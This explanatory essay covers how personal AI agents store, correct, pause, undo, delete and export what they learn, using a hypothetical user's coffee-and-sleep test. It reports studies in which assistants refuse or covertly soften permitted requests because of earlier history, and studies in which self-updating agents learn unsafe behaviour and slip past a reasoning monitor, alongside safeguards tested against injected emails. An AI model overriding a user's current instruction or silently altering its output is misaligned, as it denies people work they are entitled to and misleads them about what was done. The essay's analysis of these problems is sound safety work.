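In June 2026, OpenAI began to replace ChatGPT's list of separate memories with a running summary, which made its memory easier to read but harder to trace. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reported that the summary gives users greater visibility, while Tech Times' *ChatGPT Memory Dreaming Update* (2026) reported that the change limits the audit trail. Both descriptions are consistent with OpenAI's statement that the summary may omit details and that the sources under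 an answer may not include every factor that shaped it. Users can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers, but the reply is newly generated text and could leave things out too.

Correcting an entry is only useful if the agent also updates the conclusions it drew from that entry. Suppose the watch's battery died during one of Mara's 18 coffee nights, so it recorded 120 minutes of sleep instead of 420. Correcting the entry raises her average sleep on coffee nights by about 17 minutes and cuts the difference between the two conditions from 40 minutes to 23. The pooled estimate falls from 21 minutes to just under 15, the smallest gain she said would be worth giving up coffee for. If the agent changes the log but doesn't recalculate, its advice will still be based on the wrong figure.

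ChatGPT also has an option called "Don't mention this again", which makes it refer to something less often without deleting the source. This suits a subject Mara finds painful, but it wouldn't be enough for a false entry, because an agent could stop mentioning coffee and still plan her afternoons around it.

### When the record outweighs a new request

Sometimes the record is accurate but the user has changed her mind. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studies cases where an assistant gives more weight to its picture of the user than to what the user has just asked for. In one public complaint, a user asked for one more image prompt, and the assistant refused, listed the day's earlier "final" attempts and called the request procrastination.

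Yang had six models spend ten rounds discussing a fired employee, Alex, with a simulated executive. The executive then asked for a message that went against the discussion, such as an offer to bring Alex back. The models wrote the message in 197 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in 4 of 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in all 45. Five of the models also received the same kind of request with no history and complied all 130 times, so the earlier conversation explains the refusals, not a general objection to such messages.

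Of the 197 messages, 71 contained changes that nobody had requested. Most of these changes softened the message without reversing the decision. In another scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out that decision, while 36 announced a pause or delay instead and the rest withheld the email.

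To find out what people do with an altered message, Yang gave 360 participants an imaginary $10,000 investment. They used an AI assistant to write a letter supporting it, later decided to withdraw, and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant's replies were scripted, and the table shows four of the six versions.

| What the assistant did | Sent any letter | Sent the cancellation they had asked for |
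|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment | 86.7% | 11.7% |
| Asked whether they wanted its view first | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Openly resisted | 59.6% | 59.6% |

With the altered letter, 75% of participants sent the suspension. They gave the assistant about the same low rating for trying to change their minds as people whose assistant had complied. Eleven of the 45 who sent it still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel.

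The effect on real decisions could be smaller. No money was at stake, and participants could request changes to the letter but couldn't edit it themselves. Many weren't firmly committed, since 43% of those who got the right letter later said they would rather suspend the investment. The histories came from single conversations or a scripted story, so Yang didn't test memory that builds up over months.

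Yang concludes that the assistant should follow the user's current instruction if it is permissible. If the assistant departs from that instruction, it should say so outside the letter and get approval. This requires software that compares the result with the request. If Mara asks her agent to order a coffee for Thursday, it may mention the test, but it shouldn't order decaf without telling her.

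The agent also needs to record who made each rule. A programmer in Yang's collection had told an assistant at the start of a project not to provide complete code, and was delighted when it later refused to. If Mara sets a rule for herself, the agent can remind her of it when she wavers. It doesn't have the same grounds to remind her of a rule that it inferred from her habits.

### Limiting and pausing the learning

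Mara may want her agent to learn about her sleep without using that information at work. An instruction such as "don't use health information in work emails" works only if the model follows it every time. A filter that removes health entries before the model starts writing is safer because the model doesn't receive the information and so can't reveal it. ChatGPT's project-only memory sets a similar boundary by letting chats within a project draw on one another, while preventing project chats and outside chats from drawing on each other.

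Anything the agent infers has to keep the labels of the data it came from. For example, the agent may infer from Mara's sleep log that she is slow on Friday mornings. If it files this under work because it looks like a fact about her work, the filter will let it through.

Pausing an agent's memory requires two switches, because an agent that stops saving new entries can still use old ones. Temporary chats in ChatGPT create no memories, and the user chooses at the start whether they can use existing ones. OpenAI doesn't use these chats to improve its models while they remain temporary, but it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety.

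Switching off ChatGPT's memory can be less effective than it appears. The chats stay in the user's history, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user switches memory back on. OpenAI also still uses context in some limited ways for rare, high-risk situations, whatever the memory setting.

Suppose Mara pauses her agent's learning for two weeks while her father is in hospital. If the agent reads her chats from those weeks when she turns learning back on, the pause has only delayed the learning. The agent therefore needs to mark those dates so that no later process uses their data. It should also treat those nights as missing data, because two weeks of hospital coffee and worry could distort its estimate.

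### Approving an update

Mara could insist on approving every lasting change before it takes effect. But a harmful update can look sensible when the agent proposes it.

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a fictional person's emails, calendar, finances and health records. Each agent could rewrite its standing instructions, how it handled memory, or its tools. It learned from feedback on five ordinary tasks, then stopped learning and did five more in which the same lessons might do harm. The pressure came from ordinary requests for faster or more complete work, not from attacks. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only when told to, instead of by default.

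The agents that learned completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for matching agents that couldn't update themselves. They also failed 43.9% of the safety tests, while the matching agents failed none. The safety comparison overstates the danger because the researchers picked tests the non-learning agent had passed, then revised them in search of failures. Across all the test versions they tried, the failure rates were 32% with learning and 24% without. Those versions also came from a search for failures, so neither safety comparison shows how often learning would cause harm in everyday use.

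Changes to tools led to failures in 56% of tests, compared with 39% for changes to instructions and 37% for changes to memory. A monitor that read one model's written reasoning caught 71% of its harmful outputs and wrongly flagged about 10% of the safe ones. The monitor caught only 55% when the agent had been changing its tools, because the reasoning could look harmless even when the tool was faulty.

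A better approach is to test what the agent does after an update. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a report by the developers of a personal health assistant called Kicker, describes such a test. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, which here means only changes to the assistant's written instructions. The procedure has five steps:

1. It runs the current and proposed instructions on the same test cases.
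2. It repeats any failures to see whether they recur.
3. It temporarily undoes parts of the change to find the cause.
4. It tries up to two repairs.
5. It adopts the result only if the measured risk is below a fixed limit and no higher than before, and the assistant is still about as useful. If no version passes, the current one stays in use.

The Kicker team tried two deliberately risky edits on three models. One encouraged the assistant to accept reasonable offers on its owner's behalf. The other added pressure to empty the inbox, share details on request and stop asking questions. The procedure rejected 20 of 21 update attempts, 12 because of risk and 8 because they failed the test of usefulness. On Qwen3-14B, the weakest of the three models, adopting the edits without a test would have raised the share of attack runs with a violation from 15% to 28% for one edit and 39% for the other.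 (In these runs, an email tries to misdirect the assistant.)

The 20 edits that the procedure rejected were designed to cause trouble, so these rejections don't show how it would handle ordinary updates. On GPT-5.6 Sol, seven of the eight rejections were for reasons unrelated to risk.

In a separate experiment on GPT-5.6 Luna, a repaired update reduced violations from 9 in 84 runs to none, as did a broad handwritten rule about the owner's authority. Even if the 84 runs were independent, zero violations would be compatible with a true violation rate of about 3.5%. The results also come from a developer's own report on synthetic cases, and a language model helped score the answers. A builder should probably write the simple rule first and use the procedure to check updates against it. The procedure's last step may be its most useful part, because it results in no change whenever the evidence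 is poor.

Some updates still need Mara's approval after passing a test, because she may not want them. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how often an agent should ask for approval. The agent wrote messages for 450 people in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. It asked some people before sending every message, others only when software detected possibly sensitive information, and the rest never.

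People felt more in control when the agent asked only at risky moments than when it asked every time (estimated difference 0.48, 95% interval 0.09 to 0.84). They were also somewhat better at recognising whether the agent had leaked private information (68%, compared with 62% for those asked every time and 58% for those never asked). With about 150 people in each group, though, chance alone would produce a six-point gap more than a quarter of the time. The approach also depends on the detector, which missed about 16% of the leaks.

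The study concerned messages, but approving updates probably works similarly. If Mara's agent makes 20 small changes a week, asking about each would send her over a thousand requests a year, and she would soon stop reading them. The agent could record each night's sleep without asking, but it should ask before it changes a goal, uses information in a new area, shares anything, or adopts a rule containing "always", since Das and colleagues found that such rules often overrode safety instructions.

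### Undoing an update

An agent can undo an update only if it has kept an earlier version. *Safe Personal RSI* suggests that keeping one is worth the storage. On test cases about making commitments, Qwen3-14B broke the rules in 30% of runs with its original instructions and 82% with a risky edit to them. Undoing parts of the edit brought the rate down to 34%, while keeping the edit and adding a warning left it at 77%. The procedure repeated some cases more than others, so these rates aren't exactly comparable, but the gap between the two fixes is large.

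Returning to an old version also discards everything the agent has learned since. If Mara's agent learned something useful in May and something false in June, going back to April loses both. To remove only the false lesson, the agent has to start from the April version and replay every later event except those that led to the false lesson. This requires a complete log of events and a record of which events led to each update.

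It can also be hard to tell which update to undo. Das and colleagues could trace failures to the learning process as a whole but not to a single update. Tracing a failure to one update would have required a copy of the agent that differed only in that update. A personal agent that stores its updates separately could build such a copy and run both versions on the same request.

### "Forget my coffee test"

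Deleting information is harder than undoing a change, because the information also has to be removed from the old versions and the log. If Mara asks her agent to forget the coffee test, the agent has to delete it from at least four places.

| Place | What it holds | What the agent must do | What could survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 36 nights of sleep, the daily instructions and the chats about them | Delete the entries and the chats | Copies held by the maker of the watch, and backups |
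| Memory note | "Skipping afternoon coffee adds about 20 minutes" | Delete the note and prevent a rewrite | A summary that repeats it |
| User model | The estimate of 21 minutes | Recalculate without the test | The reminder, and guesses such as "sensitive to caffeine" |
| Pooled model | Nothing, if the agent respected her refusal to share | Check that this is true | Her influence on other people's advice, if she had agreed |

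The agent should first ask what she means. She may want to keep her sleep record and delete only the coffee entries. The later test of reminder times also shows that she was trying to avoid coffee, so she has to decide whether to delete that too.

A deleted memory note may come back. In another part of *Safe Personal RSI*, the researchers deleted a travel itinerary from their assistant's memory and confirmed it was gone from the database. They then left the assistant idle for 11 minutes, and the entry came back. A background process had probably reread the original message and the conversation, which had not been deleted. When the team repeated the idle test with four models, the entry returned in 10 of 12 runs.

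That test covered only the deletion of a single entry. The system can also forget everything about a subject by clearing summaries, cancelling background work and moving the bookmark that records how far the software has read, but the researchers didn't test this. For Mara, moving the bookmark would stop the agent from rereading old chats, but the agent might then miss things she wanted it to learn from them. A note such as "never store anything about coffee and sleep" would be more precise, but it would itself be a trace of her test.

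In ChatGPT, too, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory made from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat. Exame's *Como ver o que o ChatGPT lembra sobre você* (2026) therefore advises readers to delete both. The same information may also be in files, archived chats or connected apps. *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a memory summary can outlast the chat it came from by 30 days. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the account at once, and the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days unless it has already de-identified the chat.

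The estimate in the user model should return to 10 minutes, the average for other people. The agent can check this by comparing its answers with those of a copy rebuilt from the remaining log. If the agent still predicts 21 minutes, some trace of the test remains.

If Mara had agreed to share her results, removing her result $y$ from a simple average $m$ of $n$ people would be easy:

$$m' = \frac{n\,m - y}{n-1}$$

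If 1,000 people average 10 minutes, removing her 40 minutes lowers the average to 9.97. There is no similar formula for removing her data from a neural network trained on the same people. The sure way is to retrain it without her data, which a company is unlikely to do for one person. The company could instead leave her data out of the next scheduled training run, but it should tell her the date of that run before she agrees to share anything.

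Some traces may have to remain. The agent's maker may need to keep the consent record, which includes the question and both predictions, to prove that Mara agreed to the test. An honest reply to her request would list what the agent deleted, what will expire and when, and what it can't remove.

### Taking the record elsewhere

If Mara switches to another agent, it will need more than the conclusion that coffee reduces her sleep by about 20 minutes. If the new agent treats the pooled estimate of 21 minutes as her own result and combines it with other people's average again, it will count those people twice. It will then get 17 minutes and be too confident in that estimate. The export should therefore include the individual nights, the unpooled estimate of 40 minutes with its standard error, the method, and the permissions attached to the data. Learning stored in a model's weights usually can't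 be transferred to a different model.

Article 20 of the GDPR gives people a right to receive the data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable form, if the company uses it on the basis of consent or a contract. Under European regulators' guidance, this right covers readings from a wearable device but not what a company infers from them. Mara could therefore obtain the data from her nights but perhaps not the estimate based on it, which is one more reason to keep enough raw data to recalculate the estimate.

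### Who should hold the record

A company that holds the record can back it up, protect it and make it available on all of Mara's devices. It can also pool results, if she agrees. But she has to trust the company to delete what it promises to, and the company can change how the memory works, as OpenAI did in June 2026.

If Mara keeps the record on her own device, she can inspect, copy and delete the files, but she could also lose them if she loses her phone. Unless the model also runs on her device, the agent still has to send the relevant parts of the record to a company each time she asks a question. Zhang and colleagues found that a smaller open model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about as good at detecting leaks as the model in their study, so at least that check might run on her device.

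Glasp, which sells a place to keep notes, argues that notes people write themselves are the one kind of memory no company can silently rewrite. The point is reasonable, but Mara would still need a way to calculate the effect of her coffee. Letting users hold the agent's files doesn't make its learning safe. Das and colleagues' agents kept their instructions and memory in ordinary files and still learned harmful lessons.

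For a personal agent, a split arrangement seems best. Mara would hold the full log and the list of permissions, and the company would get a working copy that expires after, say, 30 days unless her device renews it. If she deleted something, the company's copy would disappear within 30 days even if the deletion request failed. She would still have to share results separately for pooling and manage her own backups, so many people would reasonably prefer to leave everything with the company.

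### Most people leave the settings alone

Even if these controls work perfectly, they could do little good, because few people may use them. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in 2001 that far more employees joined a company pension plan when the employer enrolled them automatically, and that many kept the contribution rate and fund it had picked for them. Choosing a pension matters more to most people than editing what an agent remembers, so they may be even less likely to change an agent's defaults.

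People also miss problems that are in front of them. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 37% of the people whose agent had full access to their information didn't recognise that it had revealed something they had marked as private. In Yang's study, most people sent the wrong letter even though the full text was on the screen. Neither study measured how often people open a settings page, but someone who overlooks a mistake has no reason to look for the control that would fix it.

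Most users therefore depend on the defaults. Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at around 1.2 billion in late September 2026. If one in ten reviewed their memory settings, more than a billion would still have the settings OpenAI chose. Some of these defaults protect users. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information such as health details unless the user asks it to, and it doesn't train models on business customers' content by default.

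By default, Mara's agent could use what it learns only in the area where it learned it, share nothing, and delete everything derived from an entry when she deletes that entry. It could also drop any guess she hasn't confirmed within 90 days. That rule shouldn't apply to the coffee result, which took her seven weeks to obtain, so the agent has to distinguish what it guessed from what it tested. Controls remain useful for the minority who want different settings, and for everyone else when something goes wrong.
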